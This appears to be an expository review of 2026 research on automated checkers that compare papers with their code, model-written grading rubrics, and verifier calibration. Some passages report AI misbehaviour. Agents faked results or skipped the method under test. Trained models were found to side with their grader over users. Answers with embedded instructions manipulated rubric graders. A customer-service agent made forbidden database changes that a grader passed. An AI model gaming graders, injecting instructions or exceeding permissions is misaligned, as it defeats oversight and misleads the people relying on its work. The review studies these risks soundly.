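Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each model the paper's text and as much of the repository as would fit, and asked for a list of mismatches. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, decided whether any item on the list matched the known one. Its F1 was 87.5% on 1,039 pairs that people had also judged. These are some of the April 2026 results:

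| Model | Recall, real cases | Recall, synthetic cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% |

The best models found 43 of the 92 real mismatches. GPT-5 did far better on the synthetic cases, perhaps partly because it had written them. The synthetic set also has proportionally fewer paper omissions, which are the hardest type to find. Models that did well on one set generally did well on the other (correlation 0.94), so synthetic mismatches are useful for ranking checkers but poor for estimating how many real mismatches a checker will catch. Tests that plant errors in whole studies may have the same weakness.

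Across real and synthetic cases combined, GPT-5 found 68.0% of differences but only 51.6% of paper omissions. This gap may be partly because models were instructed not to report information missing from the paper, such as training settings.

Long inputs also make mismatches harder to find. GPT-5 found 77.5% of mismatches when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the input, but only 50.7% when some of it came after the first 131,000.

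Most models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely outside their training data. The models may have memorised some of the older papers, or discussions of them. When the eight best models received only the code, their average recall on real cases fell from 39.9% to 20.8%, so they still found about half as many mismatches without the paper. Some repositories summarise the paper in their documentation, but memorisation probably helped too. A model can't have memorised a study that a research agent has just finished, so even 46.7% may be too optimistic for new work.

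### Measuring false alarms

The main test measured only recall, because a report that matches no known mismatch may still be correct. To estimate false alarms, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 unmatched reports by hand. Judging a report takes a detailed understanding of the paper and its code, so they used 20 papers from their own fields, language processing and computer vision. They found that 10 of GPT-5's 70 reports were wrong, as were 3 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51 and 34 of GPT-OSS 20B's 103. GPT-OSS 20B often misread the code, for example when a variable had a different name in the paper.

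They then added the confirmed reports to the known mismatches, leaving out minor ones. This gave 129 mismatches in 20 papers, or more than six per paper. The 81 real mismatches in the January dataset came from 67 papers, so the people who filed issues and reproduced studies had probably missed or not reported many others. GPT-5 found only 51.2% of the 129, even though its own reports had helped to build the list.

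A checker can correctly report a mismatch that is unimportant. For *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares sentences in bioinformatics papers with functions in the code. They attributed 55% of the mismatches it found in published software to details that the developers probably considered inessential, such as the choice of a standard optimiser. In another case, the missing component existed but ran on a private server. The checker also raised false alarms when the code was in a script rather than a separate function. Xu and colleagues conclude that people still have to interpret the results.

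### Searching from both sides

In *Dude* (September 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried to raise recall by splitting the work among several agents. Dude searches once from the paper and once from the code.

In the search that starts from the paper, one agent extracts claims about the method, looking up cited work where necessary. A second agent finds the corresponding code and marks each claim as matched, partly matched, mismatched or not found. The second agent sometimes reads a vague sentence too narrowly and reports a mismatch when the code does something else that the sentence also allows. To prevent this, another agent compares the second agent's explanation with the paper and rewrites the claim if necessary, and the second agent then checks the code again. This exchange runs for at most two rounds.

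In the search that starts from the code, an agent lists notable choices that the first search didn't cover. Another agent looks for them in the paper and discards those that matter little to its contribution. For example, storing numbers at lower precision matters in a paper about compressing models, but usually not in one about a new network design. If an important choice is missing from the paper, Dude reports a paper omission.

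Liu and colleagues tested Dude on SciCoQA's real cases. Their precision figures leave out valid reports that the dataset doesn't list.

| Model and method | Recall | Precision | Tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, alone | 52.2% | 84.2% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Dude | 75.0% | 93.2% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, alone | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, two-sided search without rewriting or filtering | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 |
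| GPT-5.4, Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, alone | 64.1% | 93.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5, Dude | 82.6% | 96.2% | 0.96 |

Searching from both sides accounts for most of the gain in recall, and the rewriting and filtering reduce false alarms. The method uses only 7–22% more tokens than a single model. Across four models, recall improved most on paper omissions, by an average of 28.5 percentage points.

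The single-model scores suggest that newer models are better at this task, but they aren't directly comparable with April's 46.7%. In the September test, the models could use tools to search the code and the web, and a different model judged the matches. The issues and reports behind the real cases are public, so an agent might have come across an answer online.

A second test avoided that problem by using 20 recent papers with no existing list of mismatches. With GPT-5.4, Dude made 45 valid reports and 3 invalid ones, while the single model made 29 valid and 3 invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro made most of the validity judgments, and the researchers decided unclear cases. Gemini agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 sampled cases.

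The checker still makes mistakes. In one case, it treated a demonstration notebook as the official implementation and reported a mismatch that didn't exist. In another, apparently the FiLM case, it missed a sigmoid in the code that restricted parameters to between 0 and 1, although the paper left them unbounded.

### What recall means for an expert's time

Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches more serious than false alarms, because a human reviewer can filter out false alarms, while a miss gives false assurance. Both also affect how long the expert spends reading, since the expert has to investigate each false alarm and still has to search for any missed mismatch without knowing where it is.

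Suppose a repository has six mismatches, roughly the rate in the 20 hand-checked papers. Reading all the code takes an expert ten hours, and checking one report takes twenty minutes. A tool finds five of the six and raises one false alarm, so checking its six reports takes two hours. But finding the sixth mismatch could still take most of the ten hours. If the study has to be free of mismatches, the tool may make the check more thorough without making it shorter.

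The expert saves time only by stopping after checking the mismatches the tool reports. If a tool has recall $r$ and finds each of $k$ mismatches independently, the chance that it misses none is $r^k$. With six mismatches and Dude's best recall of 82.6%, that chance is about 32%. With a recall of 46.7%, it is about 1%, and a 95% chance would require a recall of about 99%. Misses probably cluster in long or difficult repositories, which would make the true chance somewhat higher.

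Reading only part of the material is unreliable because a checker can miss many of the defects. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts against companies' financial statements. It caught 32% of the defective drafts after looking up one line, 48% after three and 100% after all nine. The experiment didn't test human checkers.

A tool can save experts more time when they have many studies and must choose which to read. Shen and colleagues ran three checkers, all using GPT-5.4, on the 96 repositories they had audited by hand. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

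| Checker | Repositories flagged | Flagged repositories with a mismatch | Unflagged repositories with a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-Audit, an adapted earlier tool | 94 | 28 | 0 of 2 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 66 | 19 | 9 of 30 |
| ReAgent, their own system | 39 | 23 | 5 of 57 |

An expert who read only the repositories that ReAgent flagged would skip 57 of the 96 and miss 5 of the 28 that had mismatches. Using Codex the same way would let the expert skip 30 repositories, but 30% of those had a mismatch, about the same rate as in the whole collection, so Codex's approval was not useful evidence that the code matched the paper.

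False alarms were much more common here than in the tests on SciCoQA, though Shen and colleagues counted them by whole repository, not by individual report. But SciCoQA can't measure how often a checker would raise an alarm about a study whose code fully matches its paper, because every paper behind the dataset's real cases has at least one known mismatch.

Reports that a step is missing from the code can also take longer to check than reports of a difference. To check a difference, the expert can compare a passage in the paper with a few lines of code, but confirming that a step is missing may require searching the whole repository. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* thought an AI reviewer's point was correct, but hadn't read all the code and couldn't rule out that the missing check was somewhere else. Another checked an AI reviewer's point with Claude Code,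 a coding agent, which saves reading but adds a second unvalidated model.

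## Replica and rubrics written by a model

Experts take days to write a detailed rubric for a paper, and a model that looks for mismatches without a rubric misses many of them. A model can write the rubric instead. Hughes and colleagues at Inherent, an AI laboratory, did this in August 2026 for Replica, a collection of 310 replication tasks. One model wrote a rubric for each task, and another graded attempts at it. The researchers used the grades to train a research agent called Faraday. They also paid people to rank some of the attempts, to check whether the model's grades agreed with the human rankings.

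### From a paper to a score

Replica's tasks come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, finds the results figures in each paper, and the pipeline removes one of them. A research agent then gets the paper, the missing figure's caption, internet access and one-seventh of a data-centre GPU. It has an hour to run the experiment and draw the figure. Many original experiments would take far longer than that, so the agent may scale them down if the smaller version still tests the paper's claim.

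Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubrics. The researchers supplied only a short general prompt, or meta-prompt, which tells Claude how to write a rubric for any task. Claude doesn't see the missing figure, because they wanted criteria about the claim and the method, not about axis ranges and exact values. Each attempt gets a score on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the grader decides |
| --- | --- |
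| Visual fidelity | Whether the new figure resembles the original |
| Claim reproduction | Whether the results support the paper's claim |
| Implementation fidelity | Whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes |
| Experimental effort | Whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power |
| Scientific integrity | Whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat |

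Implementation fidelity is another name for faithfulness, and its criteria can be quite specific. One rubric is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, neural networks in which gates control what enters and leaves a memory cell. The paper adds "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell's contents, and claims that these help a network learn precise timing. An expert could well have written the rubric's criterion for implementation fidelity, which covers networks with and without peepholes. An agent scores 0 if it trains only one kind, 0.5 if it leaves out the peephole to one of the three gates, and 1 if it builds both kinds properly and compares them over several time intervals.

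In the same rubric, Claude also guessed from a similar figure elsewhere in the paper that the missing figure compared both kinds of network, so an agent that draws a single curve gets half marks for visual fidelity. If the original had only one curve, a correct copy would lose marks unless the grader noticed the problem, which it might because it sees the original figure.

The grader is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes in the agent's workspace, with the paper, the code and its history, and a full record of the attempt. Unlike PaperBench's grader, it can open any file and run the code, but ten minutes is too short to repeat an hour-long experiment, so it can often rerun only part of the work. It scores each dimension from 0 to 1, and the attempt's overall score is the average.

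As with PaperBench's total, an attempt can get a high overall score with an unfaithful method. An attempt with zero for implementation fidelity and full marks for everything else would still score 0.8.

People still wrote the meta-prompt and inspected every task, discarding those where the figure was still visible, wasn't a results plot or had the wrong caption. With 24 of Faraday's 659 training steps left, they also had to correct the captions of 17% of the tasks. Hughes and colleagues describe no similar inspection of the rubrics.

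### Comparing the grader with people

The researchers recruited 20 people who held or were studying for PhDs at leading universities, preferably with a paper at a major machine-learning conference. Each participant received several attempts at the same figure, along with the paper, the original figure, the code and the record of each run. They ranked the attempts from best to worst and gave reasons. The researchers paid £150 per task, with bonuses of £125 for finishing a fifth and an eighth task, so the 117 rankings cost £17,550 before bonuses. They don't report how long a ranking took.

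Of these rankings, 76 tested the grader. They covered ten tasks with six attempts each: four from different stages of Faraday's training, one by Claude Opus 4.8 and one by GPT-5.5. For comparison, a plain-prompt grader used the same model but had one prompt for all tasks, similar to the instructions for the human participants. The researchers chose tasks on which the two graders disagreed most, since tasks on which they agree can't show which is closer to human judgment.

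Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Six attempts form 15 pairs. If two rankings put 9 pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, tau is $(9-6)/15 = 0.2$. The last column below shows the share of pairs in the same order for each tau, assuming no ties.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
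| Rubric grader, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Plain-prompt grader, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric grader and people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Plain-prompt grader and people | 0.15 | about 58% |

Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the same order. The researchers write in their abstract that the grader "agrees with human assessment of replication quality", which somewhat overstates a tau of 0.19. Agreement may well be higher on ordinary tasks, because these ten were unusually contentious, but the researchers didn't measure this. People also agreed with each other only modestly, so a single expert's ranking is a noisy standard for judging a grader.

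It isn't clear that the rubrics brought the grader's judgments closer to people's. When the rubric grader and the plain-prompt grader ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, participants agreed with the rubric grader 63% of the time, but the difference from 50% could be chance (p = 0.109). The rubrics did make the grader more consistent, though a consistent grader can still repeat the same mistake. Averaging three of the rubric grader's scores removed as much noise as averaging eight from the plain-prompt grader.

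The rubric grader and the participants disagreed on several of the ten tasks, which range from a 1998 comparison of the memory requirements of digit-recognition methods to a 2026 test of language models in interactive environments. Hughes and colleagues plot the agreement for each task but don't analyse why the two disagreed. The participants gave a reason for every placement, so their comments might explain the disagreements.

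### Ranking attempts and catching errors

Even perfect agreement on rankings wouldn't show that the grader can catch an unfaithful implementation. Suppose all six attempts at the running-average paper used the batch average instead. A grader could still rank them as the experts did, based on the figures and the number of repeated runs. This would count as complete agreement in the study even if no one had noticed the swap.

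The participants ranked each attempt as a whole, so the study produced no expert labels for implementation fidelity. Without them, nobody can calculate the grader's precision or recall on fidelity. Collecting some would probably have taken little extra work, because the participants already had the paper and the code in front of them. One more question per attempt, asking whether the code implements the paper's method, would have produced 456 answers about 60 attempts.

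There is some evidence that the grader recognises unfaithful work. The researchers read the attempts in which Faraday beat its rivals by the widest margins, and found several rivals that had skipped the mechanism under test:

- One paper tests whether improvements that an agent discovers by modifying itself also help in other settings. The rival attempt wrote in a "discovered" agent by hand and never ran the search.
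- Another tests whether an agent that learns skills by exploring can reuse them on new tasks. Claude supplied a ready-made library that already contained the skills needed for those tasks.
- A materials-science figure tests models trained on low-temperature data against high-temperature data. Codex drew both sets from the same generator, which had no temperature setting, so the shift on the figure's axis didn't exist.

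A reader who saw only the figures could easily have missed these examples. But the researchers looked where the grader had already found a large difference, so we can't tell from them how many unfaithful attempts the grader passed.

### The grader as a training reward

The researchers used the grader mainly to train Faraday, a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) that plans the research and delegates the programming to Codex. They used a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes several attempts at a task, eight in this case, and shifts towards those that score above the rest. Training depends only on how the attempts score relative to each other, so the ranking study tests the grader better as a reward than as a check on faithfulness.

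Using a grader as a reward creates another problem, because the agent may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of learning to replicate papers. Faraday's training used ten tasks per step from a set of 242, so over 659 steps it had many chances to do this, seeing each task about 27 times and making more than 200 attempts at it. The same grader then scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, which came from papers applying AI to other sciences.

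As precautions, Hughes and colleagues hid the rubrics from Faraday, included integrity in the score, and gave the grader the full record of each attempt so that it could detect invented data. They also tried to get the same improvement by prompting Codex. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's instructions using earlier attempts and the grader's feedback. The final prompt barely helped. If Faraday had won through a few tricks that are easy to put into words, this process would probably have found them, but it could have missed subtler habits that raise the grader's scores.

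The researchers also argue that grading a whole attempt in retrospect is harder to game than a fixed test, because what earns a high score changes. That may be true, but the five dimensions stay the same throughout training, and an agent can learn about a hidden rubric from the scores it receives.

The human comparison of Faraday with its rivals is the strongest check. Eleven participants made 41 blind rankings, each of one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex. They preferred Faraday to Claude in 80% of the rankings and to Codex in 88%. They placed it above both in 29 of the 41 (71%), compared with the one third expected by chance.

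However, the researchers included only sets in which the grader had put Faraday at least 0.2 ahead of both rivals. So the result shows that people usually agree when the grader scores Faraday clearly ahead, though in 12 of the 41 rankings they put another agent first or joint first. Faraday's average advantage on the held-out tasks was much smaller, at 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

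On the training tasks, Faraday did better than Claude on experimental effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity, but only about as well on implementation fidelity and integrity. Matching Claude is still an achievement for a small model, but Faraday's lead came from other parts of the rubric, so a higher overall score from this grader isn't evidence of more faithful code.

Other research suggests that worrying about the reward is justified. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI looked for models that try to please their grader. They trained models on invented documents that gave the grader and the users or developers opposite preferences, then observed whose preferences the models followed. The preferences had to conflict because a model told only that its grader likes a certain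 coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. When the researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, later versions sided more with the grader.

Hughes and colleagues did not run this test on Faraday, whose training was different from a frontier model's and much shorter. If Faraday has this tendency, hiding the rubric would offer limited protection, since a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without seeing the criteria. An agent can also attack the grader directly by embedding instructions in its answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites tests in which such instructions manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average.

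Hughes and colleagues also used the grader on two kinds of task unlike those they had tested it on. It ranked Faraday above Codex on 19 of 20 invented variants of published experiments, each with different data or a different claim. It ranked Faraday above Claude on five of eight experiments that allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs. They note that they had no human ratings for either kind of task.

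### How good are machine-written rubrics?

Other studies in 2026 compared machine-written rubrics with human ones directly, and their results appear to conflict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers to instructions. People wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Model graders that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time, and there was a 27% accuracy gap between model-written and human rubrics. Extra computation at grading time kept helping with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with model-written ones.

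The models were good at checking explicit requirements but often missed implicit ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks even if the instruction doesn't mention them. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Some of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, were also much weaker than the one that wrote Replica's rubrics.

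*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for software documentation. Its rubrics list what an update to a project's documentation should contain. To test them, the researchers asked project maintainers to write rubrics independently for 23 updates. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, missed 7.0% and conflicted with 2.1%. When the researchers graded the same updates with both kinds of rubric, the order matched in 85% of within-task comparisons.

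The overlap was much lower in the other direction, where only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria matched anything in the maintainers' rubrics. More than half of the unmatched criteria were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting conventions. Experts who later saw the generated rubrics often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of. Writing a maintainer's rubric took 30 to 60 minutes, even though a model drafted it from the maintainer's review comments. That is far less time than PaperBench's rubrics needed, but it was still too long to do for the whole benchmark.

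These studies gave the rubric writer very different amounts of help. In RubricBench, the model had only the instruction. In DoGBench, it could read the repository, browse the internet, run the software and compare several candidate updates. A second model then challenged the draft, and the two exchanged messages about disputed criteria, 28 in one case. The studies also measured different things. A rubric can cover nine-tenths of an expert's criteria and still fail to separate two answers if it omits the criterion on which they differ.

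Replica's rubrics probably fall in between. Claude had the whole paper, which describes most of the method, but papers leave some choices unstated, and these resemble RubricBench's implicit requirements. Hughes and colleagues also don't describe a second model auditing the rubrics. If Claude omitted the criterion that the average must persist between batches, a grader who carefully applied every other criterion could still give full marks to an implementation that gets this wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two examples of generated rubrics that let a wrong answer pass, one because it lacked an essential criterion and the other because it stated a criterion too vaguely.

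Whether a generated rubric is good enough also depends on its use. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 health questions with expert-written rubrics. When a model edited answers to fail every criterion in a generated rubric, the answers lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. When the model instead edited answers to pass every generated criterion, only rubrics by Claude Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, and those answers met just 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed.

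A generated rubric may therefore be useful for detecting that work has got worse but still be a poor target for improvement. That matters for Replica, which used generated rubrics as a target. The size of the effect could be quite different for papers, because health questions aren't replications and the models that wrote the health rubrics saw only the question. Still, the usual comparisons of criteria and scores didn't reveal the asymmetry, and DoGBench's coverage figure might not either.

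Rubrics for papers and code also vary with the model that writes them and from one run to the next. In *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026), a study of rebuilding interactive software from published descriptions, Claude Code wrote an average of 35.1 tests per system and Gemini wrote 10.25. The lengths of their rubrics were only weakly correlated across the 20 systems. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics were almost the same length on average, but switching between them changed an attempt's score about four times as much as regrading it with the same rubric.

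This makes Replica's consistency less reassuring. Hughes and colleagues generated one rubric per task and measured consistency by rerunning the grader, so their figures don't measure how much the scores would change if Claude wrote the rubrics again. Generating several rubrics per task and comparing the results would test this cheaply and without experts, although it would measure only stability, not correctness.

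### Comparing work instead of scoring it

The human studies of Replica used rankings rather than rubrics. There is evidence that ranking uses experts' time efficiently. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers compared pairs of answers for some tasks and scored answers against expert-written rubrics for others.

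| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Correlation with the intended order of quality | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of judgments favouring the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The correlation looks much better than the share of individual judgments because it pools many lawyers' judgments on each task. Automated graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

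Part of the advantage may come from answer length. Better answers tended to be longer, and about 66% of the lawyers' preference for them, measured above chance, was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce the preference from 66.9% to roughly 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. This adjustment may be too harsh, since a thorough legal answer often needs to be longer. Rewarding length would be worrying for research code, though, because a long repository with a polished write-up can still implement the wrong method.

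How much time comparison saves also depends on the number of attempts. Six attempts form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair at the lawyers' speed would take 29 minutes, about as long as scoring all six with a rubric, though an efficient procedure would skip some pairs. Comparison is also not always faster per judgment. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where a judgment took about ten seconds, it was not significantly faster.

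For a faithfulness check, the bigger limitation is that comparison only shows which of two pieces of work is better. *SoK* concludes that pairwise grading, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams. Checking a new study is more like an exam, because there is usually no second attempt to compare it with, and the better of two attempts could still use the wrong average. Rubric scores also show which criterion failed, so whoever fixes the code knows where to start.

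## CRED and the checking of 1,000 AI-written economics papers

Hughes and colleagues tested whether Replica's grader ranked attempts as people did, but not how often it missed an unfaithful one. A project at the University of Zurich measured misses directly by counting how many planted errors automated checkers found in economics papers. This method needs few expert labels, because whoever plants an error already knows where it is.

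The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project generated 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies between January and April 2026, about eight a day. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) explain in *Verifying the Verifiers* that skilled labour was too expensive for them to review every paper by hand. If each review took ten hours, which is a rough guess, one person working full time would have needed about five years.

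According to *Project APE*, a summary of the project's methodology, the coding agent Claude Code proposes ideas, fetches public data, writes the analysis scripts and drafts each paper. A group of 11 models from seven providers then helps review the drafts and audit the code, and each paper competes against published research in a tournament. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott still didn't know how good the papers were, because an automated assessment is only as good as the model that produces it.

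### How the benchmark works

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first made a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). They don't claim that it covers every error, and they expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The results here are based on version 0.92.

The benchmark then gives a checker, called a verifier, papers with planted errors of these types. A scoring method determines whether the verifier's report includes the planted error, and the verifier's recall is the share of planted errors it reports.

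Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give an example of the claims a verifier should be able to check. A paper uses panel data from the US Census Bureau, which follow the same places over several years. It reports that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. The method is a two-way fixed effects regression:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

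Here $y_{it}$ is the outcome in place $i$ in year $t$, and $D_{it}$ is 1 if the policy was in force and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between places, $\gamma_t$ accounts for changes that affect every place in the same year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the policy.

Suppose the paper gives a standard error of 6.4 points. Dividing 15 by 6.4 gives 2.3, which matches a p-value of 0.02. Someone could plant an error by changing the standard error to 9.0, since the ratio would then be 1.7, which implies a p-value of about 0.10 rather than 0.02. A verifier could find this error with a text-only check, which covers the paper but not the code. Someone could instead delete $\gamma_t$ from the analysis script and leave the paper unchanged. The code would then be unfaithful to the paper, which would still describe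 both terms, so only a verifier that examined the code or its output could find the error.

Each of these invented edits takes about a minute. The scorer still has to decide how specific a report must be, because "the standard errors look unreliable" might be a lucky guess. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of errors in scientific papers, tests whether models can locate an error as well as identify it.

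### What planting saves, and what it leaves to experts

Measuring recall on natural errors takes a lot of expert time, because an expert has to read the whole paper and try to find every error in it. The expert may still miss some, as the unreported mismatches in SciCoQA's papers suggest.

When errors are planted, the list of errors that count towards the score is complete by construction. Each error can also test any number of verifiers. By September 2026 the main CRED sample covered 80 configurations, each combining a model with particular settings and software. Adding another takes computing time but no new expert labels.

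Experts are still useful for writing the codebook and for confirming that each planted edit is really an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a separate benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten papers, acknowledges that nobody read all ten papers closely and checked every error by hand. If five of the 100 edits turned out to be harmless, a checker that caught every real error would still score only 95%.

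Measuring precision takes more expert work because, as with SciCoQA, a report that matches no known error may still be correct. Experts' decisions on such reports are also harder to reuse, since a new model will produce different reports. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott thank one expert, Bente Presse, for adjudicating reports in their precision test. If she worked alone, we can't tell from her judgments how often two experts would disagree.

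The researchers tested precision with Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it. Their highest recall figure is for a newer model, Codex 5.6 Sol, so the precision and recall figures describe different verifiers. The difference matters because a verifier can raise its recall by flagging more, as Static-Audit did.

### Recall and price

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report rapid progress on papers with one planted error each.

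| Date | Best models | Recall | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | First reasoning models | about 30% | More than two in three |
| February 2026 | Best available | about 83% | One in six |
| July 2026 | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | One in a hundred |

The increase from 83% to 99% cut the number of missed errors by a factor of about 17, compared with about four for the increase from 30% to 83%, which was larger in percentage points.

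The price of checking also fell. The researchers measure it by the cheapest verifier that reaches a given recall. At 50% recall, the price fell roughly 90-fold in a year, halving about every eight weeks. At 20% recall, it fell more than 400-fold in eight months. For example, if checking one paper at 50% recall had initially cost $9, the cost of checking all 1,000 would have fallen from $9,000 to about $100 over the year.

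A verifier that misses half of all errors, let alone four-fifths, is too unreliable to use alone, but several cheap ones can be combined. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that ensembles built largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were highly cost-effective. If five verifiers each had 20% recall and missed errors independently, at least one would find a given error 67% of the time. Real models tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. If an ensemble accepts every error its members report, its results also include all of their false alarms.

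As automated reading gets cheaper, most of the cost of checking papers comes from having experts review the issues it reports. In a check of 100 published economics papers for *The Economist*, the research-verification firm Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. At that rate, an expert who spent five minutes on each issue would need nearly 3,500 hours to get through 1,000 papers. The expert could save most of this time by looking only at issues reported as severe, if the verifier could be trusted to judge severity.

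### Papers with several errors

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested 18 configurations on papers with two planted errors, in what they call the interference panel, and found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. A verifier may find the most obvious problem and then search less carefully for others.

If errors were found independently of each other, 99% recall would give a 90% chance of finding all ten errors in a paper. The chance is lower because errors interfere with each other's detection. The papers most in need of checking probably have many errors, and recall measured on single errors is least informative for those papers.

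Other benchmarks with planted errors report lower recall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* uses an average of ten planted errors per paper. It cites a study with very similar results by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The group's best configuration recovered 71.6% of the planted errors. The number of errors per paper could explain part of the gap between 71.6% and 99%, but the fields, error types, checkers and scoring also differ.

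Interference does less harm when the aim is to reject bad papers. Suppose recall drops to 80% per error, misses are independent, and a paper has three severe errors. The verifier would still find at least one about 99% of the time, but it would find all three only about half the time, so an author who fixed every error it found could easily be left with a severe one.

### Deciding when to skip the expert

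An obvious way to save expert time is to have the verifier give a confidence score with each verdict, and to send a paper to an expert only if the score is low. For this to work, the scores must be calibrated. A verifier is calibrated if its verdicts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

$$P(\text{verdict is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifier's confidence scores too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. Suppose a verifier assigns 98% confidence to its verdicts on 600 papers, and an expert skips those papers because of the high scores. The expert would miss 12 wrong verdicts if the scores were calibrated, but 90 if only 85% of the verdicts were right.

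A common summary measure, expected calibration error, can hide this problem. It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

If the 400 less confident verdicts are right exactly 70% of the time, the measure is $0.6 \times 0.13 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.078$, or about 8 points. All of that error comes from the 600 more confident verdicts, which no expert will read and where the error is 13 points.

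Researchers can correct the scores by measuring how often verdicts are right at each confidence level. This is easier with planted errors, but the corrected scores would then apply only to planted errors. Correcting them for natural errors requires expert labels.

Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem either. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have a panel of ten configurations for repeatability, but a grader can repeat a wrong verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this on agents doing airline and retail customer service. A model grader repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change to a database. The grader passed at least ten of them, and a stronger model passed six. A simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred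 caught all 11 without using a model.

The CRED researchers also try to make parts of their verifiers deterministic, so that less depends on a model's varying output. Recomputing a p-value from an estimate and its standard error is a good candidate, because a program does it the same way every time and the result's correctness doesn't depend on a confidence score.

Some grading can be left to a model at a measured risk. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026) set a limit on the error rate among the cases a model grades alone, and calculated what share of cases it could grade within that limit. Many agents attempt the same tasks, so a model that misinterprets one task may misgrade every attempt at it. A simple method that treats the attempts as independent could give a share of 98% and still exceed the error limit in 17.5% of resampled sets of tasks.

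Ni's alternative resamples whole tasks, with all their attempts, so that 50 attempts at one task don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. With an error limit of 10%, a small model trained to grade could take over 30% to 59% of the grading on collections of tool-use and web tasks. No frontier model tested qualified on both main collections. Methods with stricter guarantees certified nothing at realistic numbers of tasks.

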